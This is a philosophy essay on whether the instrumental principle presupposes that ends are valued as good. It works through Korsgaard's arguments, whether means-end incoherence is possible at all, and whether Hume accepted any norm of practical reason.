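# Does the instrumental principle presuppose that ends are valued as good?

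## The instrumental principle and four things it might presuppose

The instrumental principle is the norm that someone who has an end should take the means they believe necessary to it, or else give up the end. It is probably the least disputed principle of practical reason, the capacity to settle by reflection what to do. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observed that most philosophers took the principle for granted without explaining where its authority comes from. She argued that people are required to take the means to their ends only if there are also ends they ought to have, which would mean that the instrumental principle cannot be the whole of practical reason. Whether she was right depends on what it is to have an end, and on what goes wrong when someone has one but does not take the means to it.

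Suppose Joan has a decaying tooth and intends to keep it. She believes she will lose it unless she sees a dentist, but she does not go. She hasn't changed her mind about keeping the tooth or about needing a dentist to save it.

Joan's end, the thing she intends to bring about, is keeping the tooth, and her means is going to the dentist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses "means" only for the actions, intentions and decisions that put tools or resources to use, although in everyday speech the tools and resources themselves are often called means. An action can be a means by causing the end, by being part of it (as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata), or by meeting a precondition for it (as when someone registers for a conference in order to attend).

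Joan also has desires, such as to avoid the drill and to keep the afternoon free. A desire in this sense is an urge or attraction that she may simply find in herself, while an intention is a commitment to act. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) draws this distinction by contrasting wanting or wishing for an end with willing it, which means setting oneself to cause it. Calling the instrumental principle normative means that it can bind or guide Joan, so that her staying at home is a fault in her and not just a departure from how people usually behave.

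### What exactly the fault is

Joan's story is still too loose to show that she is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the fault as a combination of three things at a single time. A person

- intends to achieve E,
- believes that she will achieve E only if she now intends M, and
- does not now intend M.

Anyone in this state is means-end incoherent and violates some requirement. The entry leaves open which requirement that is and whether people always have reason to comply with it. A stricter version replaces the last condition with a refusal to intend M.

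The belief must be that the means is necessary. Someone who intends to get to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can decline to fly without incoherence, because she may plan to go by sea. Even the most efficient means can be optional. Flying may be the best way from London to Paris, but Way points out in *Instrumental Rationality* that a slower route that passes the homes of friends might be the rational choice.

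The belief also has to be that *intending* the means is necessary, not just that the means is necessary. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dentist who intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot do it without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, since she will pull the tooth and cause the pain whether she intends the pain or not. She does need to intend to use her instruments, because otherwise she won't pull the tooth. Joan's visit to the dentist is like the use of the instruments, because it won't happen unless she intends it.

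Whether someone violates the principle also depends on timing. A new doctoral student intends to get the degree and believes that one day she will have to intend to hand in the final paperwork. She doesn't need that intention today, because she can trust herself to form it when the time comes. Similarly, if it is Monday, the surgery is open until Friday and Joan trusts herself to decide by then, she is coherent in staying at home. She is at fault only if today is her last chance and she knows it. The philosopher Joseph Raz noted that real opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

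The case is harder when someone believes, without being certain, that she will arrive on time only if she steals her neighbour's car. She won't steal it, but she sees a very small chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers would say she may rationally intend to arrive on time anyway. The encyclopedia tentatively suggests that arriving on time can be her goal or aim here without being something she intends.

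Suppose, then, that Joan knows today is her last chance and that she will get to the dentist only if she decides to go. She can stop violating the requirement by deciding to go or by giving up her goal of fixing the tooth. If the evidence allows, she can also stop believing that the dentist is necessary. The dispute about the scope of the requirement is over whether these responses are equally good.

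### Why wanting the end is not enough

None of this applies if Joan merely wants to keep the tooth. Way's example is someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film. Whatever this person does, they will fail to take the means to something they want, and that isn't irrational. Once they *intend* to finish the paper, failing to take the means is a fault, and so is intending to see the film as well. If Joan would like to keep her tooth, but would like even more never to see a dentist again, she can stay at home without violating the instrumental principle.

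An older view identifies ends with the objects of desire and treats instrumental rationality as satisfying one's desires as much as possible, an idea that expected utility theory develops mathematically. Way regards the two approaches as compatible, but they measure different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a smoker whose strongest desire is for health, but who intends out of habit to smoke and believes that he has to light up to do it. Given his desires as a whole, he ought not to intend to light up, though lighting up at least coheres with his intention to smoke. The instrumental principle concerns this more local kind of coherence.

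### A regularity, a norm, and the only norm

People usually take the means to their ends. It is a separate claim that they *should* do so, and a third claim that practical reason requires nothing else of them.

Korsgaard shows that the regularity alone does not explain why failing to take the means to one's end is a mistake in reasoning. Suppose that "you really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" means only that you would feel moved to go if you understood that your happiness depended on it. Then the "ought" is a prediction, as in "he left the office an hour ago, so he ought to be home by now". If he is not home, perhaps traffic delayed him, but nobody has reasoned badly. Korsgaard adds that people might just as predictably cry and stamp their feet when criticized, and no one would conclude that reason requires it.

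The instrumental principle is the claim that people should take the means to their ends. If it holds, Joan is open to criticism whether or not she wants to be consistent. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) argue in *Practical Reason* that this makes the principle an objective norm. Many people like the principle precisely because it seems to fit a world without objective norms, so they need to explain why this one is an exception.

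Instrumentalism is the view that the instrumental principle is the only principle of practical reason. As Fehige defines it in *Instrumentalism*, only the choice of means, not the ends themselves, can be more or less rational. An instrumentalist can fault Joan for staying at home while she intends to keep the tooth, but not for caring or failing to care about the tooth.

Way distinguishes instrumentalism from the desire-based theory, which is easily confused with it. On the desire-based theory, what an agent has reason to do depends on what would satisfy her desires. A desire-based theorist can hold that Joan has a reason to keep the tooth because she wants to keep it for its own sake. That is a claim about reasons for ends, and instrumentalism, taken strictly, includes no such claims. An argument could therefore refute instrumentalism without refuting the desire-based theory.

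Even if instrumentalism is only a view about coherence, its defenders must explain two cases. It seems incoherent to refuse to intend what one believes one ought to intend, or to intend two things while believing them incompatible, but neither is obviously a failure to take the means to one's ends.

### Four readings

If intending to keep the tooth brings Joan under the principle and wanting to keep it does not, the intention must add something. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, argues against the view that it adds approval. Wallace describes a "moralizing tendency" to suppose that instrumental requirements arise only for ends the agent has endorsed as good or desirable, and objects that people pursue ends they think poorly of, often with great skill, as a resourceful procrastinator does.

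The idea that the principle presupposes valued ends is really four ideas. Applied to Joan, they are:

- The appearance reading: if Joan has the end of keeping her tooth, she must at least see something attractive or good in keeping it.
- The endorsement reading: if she has that end, she must judge that there is reason to keep the tooth.
- The worth reading: the principle calls for the visit only if the tooth really is worth keeping.
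- The required-ends reading: the principle binds Joan only if some other principle settles which ends to adopt.

The appearance and endorsement readings are about Joan's state of mind. The worth reading is about the tooth, and the required-ends reading is about what practical reason contains besides the instrumental principle.

The appearance reading descends from an old doctrine, the guise of the good, on which people take whatever they desire or pursue to be good in some way. They need not believe that it is good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows that they are the same length. Suppose Joan has a useless tooth that would come out by itself and do no harm. She accepts this and sees no reason to keep it. But the thought of losing a piece of herself bothers her, so keeping it looks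 good to her, and she resolves to keep it. Wallace thinks people do act on an appearance of good without judging that they have a reason to: a teacher can act on the attraction of a day at the beach without accepting that its pleasures are any reason to skip class.

A defender of the endorsement reading can reply that Joan, so described, does not really intend to keep the tooth. Tenenbaum's parallel in *The Guise of the Good* would support this reply. It compares a desire to a perceptual appearance, which a person may or may not accept, and an intention to a belief, in which the person has already accepted something. That may be right, but it is a further thesis about intention and needs its own argument, which the appearance reading doesn't supply.

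The endorsement reading requires only that someone judge there is *some* reason to keep the tooth, not that keeping it would be best. People who display akrasia, who knowingly and freely choose against their own judgement of what is best, often still see some reason for what they are doing. So akrasia alone does not refute the endorsement reading, though a case in which someone sees no reason at all for what they choose would.

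Now change the story so that Joan does judge that there is reason to keep the tooth, because she has read that it holds her jaw in line. It does no such thing, and the tooth is as useless as before. Joan endorses her end and the end is worthless. On the worth reading nothing calls for the visit. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain why people find this plausible: if there is nothing valuable in keeping the tooth, it is hard to see how the dentist's being necessary for it could give Joan a reason to go. Otherwise she could create reasons for almost anything just by adopting ends, a trick that philosophers call bootstrapping. But the worth reading has a cost, which Wallace and Kiesewetter also point out. Someone who neglects the means to an unreasonable end seems exactly as incoherent as someone who neglects the means to a reasonable one. Joan's mistake about her jaw doesn't make her any more consistent.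 (How a reason for an end might pass to the means, which philosophers call transmission, is a question in its own right.)

An end can also be worth pursuing without being required. Way imagines a choice between the beach and the mountains, where both trips are worth taking but there is time for only one. It isn't true that one ought to go to the beach. Joan's tooth might be a similar case. If the tooth is useful this time, but an implant would be just as good, keeping the tooth is worthwhile but optional. A standard for whether an end is good enough to pursue therefore doesn't, by itself, direct anyone to adopt that end.

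On the required-ends reading, the instrumental principle can bind Joan even if treating her tooth is optional. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* requires only that there be some normative principles, perhaps moral ones, that direct people to adopt certain ends. If there are none, Joan violates no requirement by staying at home, and neither does anyone else who ignores the means to an end. Korsgaard could therefore call instrumentalism incoherent and not just mistaken, because if the instrumental principle were the only normative principle, it would not bind anyone.

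The endorsement reading has no such consequence by itself. Joan's judgement that there is reason to keep her tooth may be false, and the reading is consistent with every judgement of that sort being false. People might be unable to pursue ends without believing there are reasons for them, even if there are no such reasons.

Korsgaard defends both the endorsement reading and the required-ends reading. Each of the four readings needs separate testing, because an argument for one may not support another.

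## Whether the instrumental principle can be broken

Joan intends to keep her tooth, knows that today is her last chance to see a dentist, and stays at home. On one common view, this description must leave something out. Someone who cares about a tooth and learns that only a dentist can save it will want to go. If Joan doesn't want to go, perhaps she doesn't care about the tooth, or hasn't understood how bad it is. On this view, nobody has to justify the instrumental principle, because people take what they believe to be the means to their ends anyway.

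Korsgaard attributes this view to the empiricist tradition, and in particular to Hume, although philosophers dispute whether Hume held it. She objects that if the view were true, the principle could not guide anyone. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A norm can guide an agent only if the agent could violate it by her own lights, that is, given what she herself believes and is after.
2. On the empiricist account, a person's end is whatever most moves her to act.
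3. So if she doesn't take the means to some supposed end, something else moved her more, and that other thing was her end.
4. So nobody ever violates the principle by her own lights. It describes what people do and guides nobody.

### Mistakes and irrationality

The phrase "by her own lights" matters because people often fail to get what they want without being irrational. In her 1999 lecture, Korsgaard describes someone who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and adds a little dry vermouth and some olives. This person is about to do the wrong thing, but her action makes perfect sense given what she believes. The mistake is in her factual judgement, not her will. She complies with the instrumental principle, since she takes what she believes to be the means to a martini.

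True practical irrationality would be a failure that remains even when the person knows the facts. The empiricist account rules this out. Under it, every apparent violation is either a factual mistake, as in the vinegar case, or a case in which the person had a different end all along. So on this account, the "ought" in Joan's case is only a prediction.

Korsgaard's test case is a heroin addict. The egoists she argues against in the lecture think that people really want only what is consistent with their happiness, so they have to say that the addict falsely believes heroin is consistent with his. On their view, the addiction may have caused the false belief, but the fault still lies in his belief, and proving to him that heroin would ruin him would stop him from wanting it.

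Addicts often have a convenient belief of this kind, such as that just this once the drug will do no harm. The egoist thinks the belief leads to the failure, but Korsgaard thinks the loss of control comes first. On her account, the addiction makes it hard for the addict to act on a reason he is able to see, and he then adopts the belief to hide his loss of control from himself. She compares him to someone who does something odd because of a post-hypnotic suggestion and, when asked why, makes up a plausible story and believes it instead of saying he doesn't know. These familiar observations are not a worked-out psychology of addiction, but they do show that finding a false belief in someone who failed to take the means doesn't establish that the belief explains the failure.

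### The guest on the windowsill

A better case would involve no false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one from the philosopher John Broome. A hotel guest knows that the building is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to go through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him.

If this is possible, someone can violate the instrumental principle without making any mistake about the facts. An empiricist will probably answer that a man who sings while he burns can't have intended to live. The singing makes this answer tempting, but the case works without the singing. Korsgaard's own examples of what can keep a person from taking the means are rage, grief, depression, terror and the painfulness of the means. If the guest instead freezes at the window in terror, the case is much easier to believe,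 and nothing about his freezing suggests that he has stopped intending to live.

If the empiricist account is a generalization about human psychology, the frozen guest looks like a counterexample. If it defines a person's end as whatever his conduct reveals, there can be no counterexamples. On that definition, the guest's end was to stay on the windowsill, and he achieved it.

Economists have a version of this definition, the doctrine of revealed preference, on which preferring one thing to another is choosing it or being disposed to choose it. Amartya Sen observed that people who prefer things in this sense can hardly avoid maximizing their own utility unless they are inconsistent. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that they can't avoid it even then. The standard example of inconsistency is someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and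 who will therefore pay a dollar for each of three swaps and end up where she began. But a man at a spa might pay a dollar each to use the hot tub, the sauna and the pool in turn, and then another dollar to get back into the hot tub. His behaviour has the same pattern as hers and nobody thinks he is irrational, so behaviour alone can't show that someone is inconsistent.

Hubin compares a principle that cannot be broken to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who wants obedience above everything else. Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no authority over anything, because he fits his orders to what will happen anyway. He forbids the prince to yawn, then orders him to yawn when the prince says he can't help it. When the prince is too frightened to yawn again, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king looks in an almanac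 and promises to command one at about twenty to eight.

### What the agent really wants

Hubin defends a broadly Humean theory of reasons, and he agrees that a theory of rationality should not work like this. The obvious repair is to separate a person's ends from what she actually does. In passages from 1997 that Hubin quotes, Korsgaard considers two ways to do it. One is to say that Joan's end is what she has *reason* to want, but this requires a rational standard for ends, which instrumentalists deny exists. The other is psychological and identifies Joan's end with what she "really wants", rather than what she happens to want at this moment. On this view, she really wants to keep the tooth, and her dread of the drill merely interferes.

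Korsgaard replies that the psychological distinction needs a normative claim as well. Joan wants to keep the tooth and also wants to avoid the drill. If she ought to act on the first desire even while the second is moving her, there must be something like a requirement of reason to do what one really wants, and calling one desire the real one doesn't supply that requirement.

Korsgaard sharpens this reply in her lecture. In one familiar sense the addict obviously does want the heroin, and she finds the idea that human beings deep down have only well-behaved desires "not only false but hilarious". So if we say he doesn't really want it, we can't mean what we mean when we rightly tell the woman with the vinegar that she doesn't really want to drink that. We presumably mean that he would not want the drug if he were thinking rationally. That is a view about which ends are rational, and the instrumental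 principle doesn't contain one.

Hubin thinks that Humeans can draw the distinction without any such view. Suppose Amelia most wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She predictably says things that start quarrels, although she isn't trying to quarrel, so what she does can differ from what she pursues. Suppose she then decides to pursue harmony because she believes it will eventually make her mother less overbearing. It never will, and only standing up to her mother would help, so what she pursues differs from what she values for its own sake. The Humean can tell her to change course without taking a view on whether healthy relationships are a rational thing to want.

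This shows that a Humean theory can disagree with what people do, but it doesn't fully answer Korsgaard. Amelia's second error, like the vinegar example, is a mistake about what will work. Hubin says that if she has no reason to think otherwise, her failure to change course doesn't reflect on her rationality at all. True irrationality requires knowing what will work and still not doing it.

*The Real Myth of Coherence* (Lee 2020) summarizes a case of that kind, which the philosopher Neil Sinhababu offers the Humean. A desire has both a settled strength and a current force, and vividness or nearness can raise its current force without changing its settled strength. Joan's desire to keep her tooth might have the greater settled strength, while her desire to avoid the drill, which is vivid and an hour away, has more force now. She then acts against her stronger desire with full knowledge of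 the facts. This description doesn't involve a judgement that teeth are worth keeping.

Appealing to settled strength still doesn't explain why it should have authority over momentary force, and Korsgaard's reply seems right here. Hubin answers that Humeans have always held that people ought to pursue what they really want, so repeating this adds nothing to their theory. But he grants that his theory goes beyond the instrumental principle because it is desire-based. Korsgaard's argument therefore counts against strict instrumentalists, while desire-based theorists must defend the further claim that people ought to pursue what they really want. Sinhababu's proposal suggests that this claim doesn't have to be a standard for which ends are rational.

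### Whether anyone could be this incoherent

A more radical response is to accept that nobody can violate the principle and conclude that it is not a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Stephen Finlay and Wooram Lee as defending the view that means-end incoherence is conceptually impossible.

Lee imagines a man who says he intends to visit a friend at three o'clock and believes he can get there only by taking a cab now. The man adds that he doesn't intend to take one, because he hates spending money on cabs. Asked whether he has given up on the visit, he says of course not. It is hard to hear this as anything but a joke. If he had said that he *wanted* or *hoped* to visit his friend, this wouldn't be puzzling.

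Lee argues that people don't react this way to the breaking of a norm. We condemn the intention to torture someone because we understand what it is to have that intention. But in the example of the man and the cab, we can't work out what state of mind he is supposed to be in. Lee explains this by arguing that a person's beliefs and intentions can't be incoherent while they are all "occurrent", meaning at work in her current thinking or action, whether or not she is conscious of them. So someone who seems to be in such a state lacks one of the attitudes she claims to have.

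Lee agrees, however, that merely stored attitudes can conflict. At midnight you decide to make an omelette for breakfast, knowing that this means breaking eggs. In the morning you discover that a conference deadline is hours away, work on your paper until noon and never think about eggs. You intended to make an omelette and believed that this required breaking eggs, but you never formed the intention to break any. Still, it would be odd to call you irrational. Lee compares you to someone listening to loud music through headphones who doesn't hear a child drowning in a normally quiet lake.

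Lee's argument from here relies on two assumptions. The first is that irrationality always leaves a person open to criticism, roughly as wrongdoing leaves her open to blame. The second is that a real requirement of coherence is strict, so violating it is always irrational. Since the omelette maker isn't open to criticism, Lee concludes that the requirement doesn't apply to attitudes that are merely stored. On Lee's view, it applies only to occurrent attitudes, which can't violate it, so the "requirement" just describes how beliefs and intentions work.

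Finlay (2010), in *Against All Reason?*, reaches a similar result by setting two conditions for an instrumental norm. It must be reasonable to expect people to comply with it, and it must be possible for them to violate it. Finlay argues that some versions of the norm meet one condition and some meet the other, but none meets both, and suggests that there is no instrumental norm of reason. Instead, on Finlay's account, each desire creates its own requirement to pursue the means.

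Finlay and Lee agree with Korsgaard that norms must be violable. Korsgaard takes the instrumental principle to be a norm and infers that people must be able to violate it, whereas Finlay and Lee think people can't violate it and infer that it isn't a norm. The dispute therefore depends on how plausible the cases of violation are.

The man and the cab may not be the best case to judge by. He is calm, he states his whole position, and his reason for not taking the cab is also a reason for dropping the visit. The frozen guest says nothing, but his intention to escape has brought him to the window and he can see that it is the only way out, so he seems to have both the intention and the belief. Lee could say that terror has destroyed his intention to live, or that he does intend to go through the window and can't carry it out. Either might be true of a particular guest, but insisting that one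 of them must be true of every guest looks a lot like the empiricist's insistence that the person never had the end.

The omelette case also seems unable to settle the matter, because the omelette maker couldn't have been expected to notice the conflict. Suppose that Joan fails to connect the tooth with the dentist because she turns her thoughts to something else whenever the subject comes up. We could reasonably expect better of her. A requirement that exempted people who couldn't have been expected to notice the conflict would excuse the omelette maker but still apply to Joan. Lee can fairly object that this is no longer a requirement on coherence alone, but it would still be a norm that people can break. Alex Worsnip's view, which Lee discusses, also leaves room for people to be incoherent. On this view, attitudes are incoherent when anyone who held them would be disposed to give one up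 on becoming fully aware of them, and people often aren't fully aware of their attitudes.

### Whether a norm requires the possibility of error

The other way to resist Korsgaard is to question her premise that norms must be violable. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, does this by separating several things the premise might mean. As Fix, in *The Error Condition*, sets them out, an agent might be subject to a principle only if

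- there is some kind of action that would violate it, whether or not she could ever perform that action (the logical interpretation);
- she could herself violate it, for whatever reason, including a false belief (the weak imperatival interpretation); or
- she could herself violate it through a genuinely practical error, one that doesn't derive from a defect in her theoretical reasoning (the strong imperatival interpretation).

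Korsgaard's distinction between mistakes and true irrationality commits her to the strong imperatival interpretation. Lavin accepts only the logical interpretation, for two reasons. First, a perfectly rational agent, whose will reliably led to correct action, would still be acting on rational principles, and the strong interpretation seems to rule out such an agent. Second, if the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow the instrumental principle, and agents must also be able to violate it, then the capacity to act seems to be partly a capacity to violate it too. Being an agent would then no more commit anyone to following the principle than to breaking it.

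Fix answers that being able to err is not a further ability. Anyone who can walk can trip, and a rock can do neither, but tripping is something that can happen to walkers because they can walk, not a second thing they know how to do. Gilbert Ryle made the same point about spelling and misspelling. Likewise, Joan's capacity to pursue ends exposes her to failing to take the means, but it is not a capacity for failing. That seems a good answer to the worry about capacities. Fix is less convincing on perfect agents. Fix says that even someone who had perfected the capacity to act could fail because of outside interference, as when forces beyond her control stop her from finishing a sandcastle. But such interference doesn't make her irrational, so it isn't obviously the kind of error Korsgaard had in mind.

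Hubin has a different reason for doubting the premise. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks were fake. Suppose a participant refuses to press the button because he thinks it wrong to harm the innocent. That norm guides him, although he couldn't have violated it by pressing the button, since that would have harmed nobody. Hubin concludes that the king's commands are disqualified because the king fits them to what his subjects would do anyway, not because nobody can disobey them.

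The definition of a person's end as whatever her conduct reveals still fails even the logical interpretation, because under that definition no action by any possible agent would count as violating the principle. It also fits the principle to behaviour in the way Hubin describes. Lavin's doubts are more help to someone who claims only that human beings in fact never fail to take the means, since a being that never erred might still be following a norm. But this person must still explain the hotel guest and say why taking the means is a matter of reason when other equally predictable behaviour is not.

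Korsgaard has to meet her own condition as well. She says in the lecture that you will an end only if you determine yourself to use the means. If that meant actually using them, Joan could not will to keep her tooth and fail to go to the dentist, and Korsgaard would have ruled out irrationality as thoroughly as the empiricist does. She needs an account of willing on which Joan can be committed to going and still stay at home.

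Showing that people can fail is not enough either. John Brunero accepts that people are sometimes means-end incoherent, but holds that their attitudes then miss their aim without any failure of reason. Byeong D. Lee (2025) objects that we can justifiably criticize such people as irrational, and that they can't deflect the criticism by saying they have no reason to be coherent. Anyone who agrees with Lee has to explain where the principle gets its authority.

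The explanation might be that people who have ends must value them, but Korsgaard's objection to the empiricist doesn't depend on this. In Broome's example, the hotel guest intends to live, knows the way out and doesn't take it. Broome doesn't say whether the guest thinks his life is worth saving, and the guest seems to be at fault either way.

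## Whether Hume accepted the instrumental principle

Many philosophers call instrumentalism the "Humean" view, after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, though they haven't always done so. Millgram (1995) points out in *Was Hume a Humean?* that an earlier critic, Aurel Kolnai, attributed it to Aristotle. If Hume was an instrumentalist, he would have to say that Joan reasons badly when she intends to keep her tooth, knows that she needs the dentist today, and stays at home. Korsgaard and several others think he would not say this, because he didn't accept even the instrumental principle. Most of the evidence comes from two sections of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

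### Reason and passion in the *Treatise*

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argues that reason alone can never move anyone to act or oppose a passion in directing the will. (His "passions" include desires and aversions as well as emotions like anger.) He thinks people reason only by working out relations among ideas, as in mathematics, or by learning from experience what causes what. Mathematics affects action only by helping people reason about causes and effects, as when a merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out what sum will pay the debt. Causes and effects matter only to people who already care about one or the other. If Joan expects pain from losing her tooth, she feels an aversion to losing it, and the aversion spreads to whatever she finds is connected with the loss. Reasoning shows her where to direct the aversion, but the impulse comes from the prospect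 of pain.

Hume infers that reason can't hold a passion back either. Only a contrary impulse could do that, and if reason could supply one, it could also produce an action by itself. He concludes that what people describe as a struggle between reason and passion is really a struggle between passions. Here he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that passions can't be contrary to reason, because they don't represent anything. He calls a passion an "original existence". When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Joan's belief about her tooth, by contrast, does represent the tooth. He thinks something can be contrary to reason only if it misrepresents how things are, which a passion can't do because it doesn't represent them at all.

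Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable, in a loose sense, in two cases. It can rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when Joan dreads a second cavity that she doesn't have. Or a person acting on a passion can choose means that won't achieve her end because she is wrong about causes and effects, as Joan would if she tried to cure the decay with peppermint oil. Even in these cases, Hume insists, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment".

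Hume closes the paragraph by saying that a passion must come with some false judgement to be unreasonable at all. Earlier in it, he says that the understanding can't condemn a passion that neither rests on a false supposition nor "chuses means insufficient for the end", and he doesn't add there that the person must be mistaken about the means. Taken alone, that sentence might leave room for an instrumental norm against knowingly choosing means that won't work. In any case, Joan chooses no means to keep her tooth, rather than insufficient ones, and she isn't mistaken about anything.

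### Knowing neglect of the means

Hume says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to "prefer even my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". The word "acknowledg'd" means that the person knows which good is greater. Hume finds this preference no more surprising than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds because of where it is placed. Joan might admit that keeping the tooth would do her more good than an afternoon without the drill, and still want the afternoon more.

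This remark excludes a rational requirement to prefer one's greater good, known as prudence, but not the instrumental principle. If Joan gives up on the tooth and takes the means to a quiet afternoon, an instrumentalist has no complaint against her either. But Hume does consider a person who knowingly chooses the worse option, and he finds no fault in her reason.

Hume next claims that passions yield to reason "without any opposition" as soon as people see that a supposition is false or that some means is insufficient. He stops longing for a fruit when someone convinces him that it doesn't taste good. If he wills an action only as a means, he becomes indifferent to it once he learns that it won't work. These are cases of dropping means that don't work, whereas Joan fails to take a means that would. Hume's claim therefore differs from the doctrine that Korsgaard attacks, on which people automatically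 take the means to their ends, though the two can sound similar. Hume is also describing what happens to people's passions, which doesn't imply that anyone whose passions failed to yield would be irrational. And he qualifies the claim elsewhere. Millgram notes that, according to Hume, someone who is already on his way may well want to keep going after he learns that the trip is pointless.

Hume comes closest to Joan's case when he remarks that an aversion spreads from an object to its causes and effects. He doesn't say that it always spreads strongly enough to outweigh other motives, and in the same section he observes that "men often act knowingly against their interest" and that they also often resist a violent passion to pursue their interests. So he could easily explain, without pretending that Joan was misinformed, that she stayed at home because her dread of the drill was stronger today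 than her calmer concern for her teeth. That doesn't quite clear him of Korsgaard's charge that he identifies a person's end with whatever most moves her, since acting against one's interest isn't the same as acting against one's end.

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume extends the argument from passions to actions. He says that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood. Passions, "volitions, and actions" are complete in themselves and can't be true or false, so they can neither conflict with reason nor conform to it. People can deserve praise or blame for their actions, but the actions "cannot be reasonable or unreasonable". Because Hume includes volitions, nobody can defend the instrumental principle against this argument by claiming that the principle concerns what people will or intend and that he was discussing only what they want.

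Hume then returns to his two exceptions, again using the example of a fruit. He wrongly takes the fruit, seen from a distance, to be delicious, and he also chooses the wrong way of reaching it. People may call his action unreasonable because of these errors, but only "in a figurative and improper way of speaking", and he says no third error can enter into reasoning about actions. This passage seems the most damaging to the view that Hume accepted the instrumental principle. Joan makes neither mistake, and neither does the hotel guest who sits on the windowsill until the fire reaches him, so if there is no third error, neither of them has made an error of reason.

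### Three arguments for the sceptical reading

Millgram, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard all conclude, by different arguments, that Hume accepted no norm of practical reason, not even an instrumental one.

Millgram reads Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions as the conclusion of the arguments around it. Hume argues that all reasoning is either mathematical or empirical, and that neither kind produces practical conclusions, so no reasoning does. For this argument to be valid, the conclusion has to cover means-end reasoning too. Hume's argument that passions are "original existences" has the same consequence. If reason concerns only truth and falsehood, and no passion is true or false, then reason can't support Joan's desire to see the dentist any more than it can support her desire to keep the tooth. Millgram adds that the image of the slave doesn't suit an instrumentalist, because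 slaves don't give their masters orders, and on the instrumentalist view a person must adopt the new desires that reasoning produces or else be irrational.

Suppose you want a persimmon and work out that you can get one by taking it from the top of the refrigerator. Nothing else competes for your attention, but you don't come to want or intend to fetch it. On Millgram's reading, Hume has to say that you aren't irrational at all. People are built so that conclusions about means usually affect what they want, and Millgram suggests that evolution could explain why. But on this reading, someone who isn't affected has made no mistake.

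Defenders of the instrumentalist reading of Hume often reply that he says only that reason *alone* can't produce action, which leaves open what reason can do together with a desire. Millgram answers that instrumentalists treat desires as premises of practical reasoning. Nearly all reasoning needs premises, so the need for a desire wouldn't distinguish practical reasoning from other kinds. The passages on error are also evidence against this defence, because when Hume says that actions can't be reasonable or unreasonable, he doesn't limit the claim to actions that reason produces alone.

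It is harder to explain why Hume believed his premises. Anyone who thinks there is practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind, alongside mathematical and empirical reasoning. Millgram's explanation is that Hume took ideas to be something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Whatever makes one picture a belief and another a daydream can't be part of the picture. If you wrote "belief" across the top of an imagined landscape, you would only be imagining a landscape with writing in the sky. So Hume distinguished these states by their vivacity, which is roughly how bright the picture is. Beliefs are brighter than imaginings, and memories are brighter than beliefs. Desires don't fit on this scale, because changing the brightness of a belief or a desire doesn't turn one into the other. Hume therefore had to treat desires as states that don't represent anything, which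 leaves reasoning nothing to work on.

Hume doesn't present the argument this way himself, but Millgram has some evidence for the reconstruction. In an appendix to the *Treatise*, Hume withdrew the claim that two ideas of the same object can differ only in vivacity. His later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) has no counterparts to the arguments that, according to Millgram, depended on that claim, and one passage in its first appendix looks distinctly instrumentalist. So Hume may have changed his mind, and the sceptical reading is best supported as a reading of the *Treatise*.

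Hampton's argument, published in the same year as Millgram's, is about reason's authority over action. Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, quotes Hampton as saying that people can act "against reason" only by failing to act on the information it gives them. They can't defy its authority, because on Hume's view it has none. Someone who doesn't do what her ends require therefore "violates no rational standards of action". Hampton relies on the passage about the lesser good. This seems a weaker basis than the denial of a third error, since an instrumentalist can accept everything Hume says about preferring a lesser good.

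Hampton also credits Hume with seeing, better than many modern instrumentalists, that even the instrumental principle is a norm, and so is as hard as any other norm to fit into a scientific picture of the world. Instrumentalists need to answer this point, but it is doubtful that Hume made it. In these two sections he never singles out a norm about means and asks what could give it authority.

One of the two arguments that Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, finds in Korsgaard begins with the premise that rational necessity guides a rational agent in deciding what to do. For example, Joan goes to the dentist because she sees that she must. Hume thinks all necessity is causal and consists in observers' concluding that the effect will follow from the cause. On his view, a desire might cause Joan to go, but nothing could make going rationally necessary. Mason replies that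 this argument assumes what is in dispute, because Hume could explain good practical thinking without rational necessity. The argument also seems to prove too much. Hume thinks beliefs have causes too, yet he drew up rules for judging causes and effects well, so he can't have thought that whatever has a cause is beyond criticism.

The other argument that Mason finds runs as follows:

1. If the instrumental principle is the only principle of practical reason, then desiring something isn't a reason to pursue it.
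2. So the principle can only mean that if you *are going to* pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means.
3. That would derive a normative conclusion from a fact about what you are going to do.
4. Hume holds that nobody can derive normative conclusions from facts.
5. So Hume can't have accepted the principle.

At most, this shows what Hume ought to have said given his other commitments, and philosophers often fail to notice what their commitments exclude. An instrumentalist could also reject the second step by saying that the principle requires Joan either to take the means or to give up the end, which doesn't imply that she has a reason to take the means. Millgram seems to have the best textual case of the three writers, because it depends on what Hume's arguments need to conclude and not on what else Hume should have seen.

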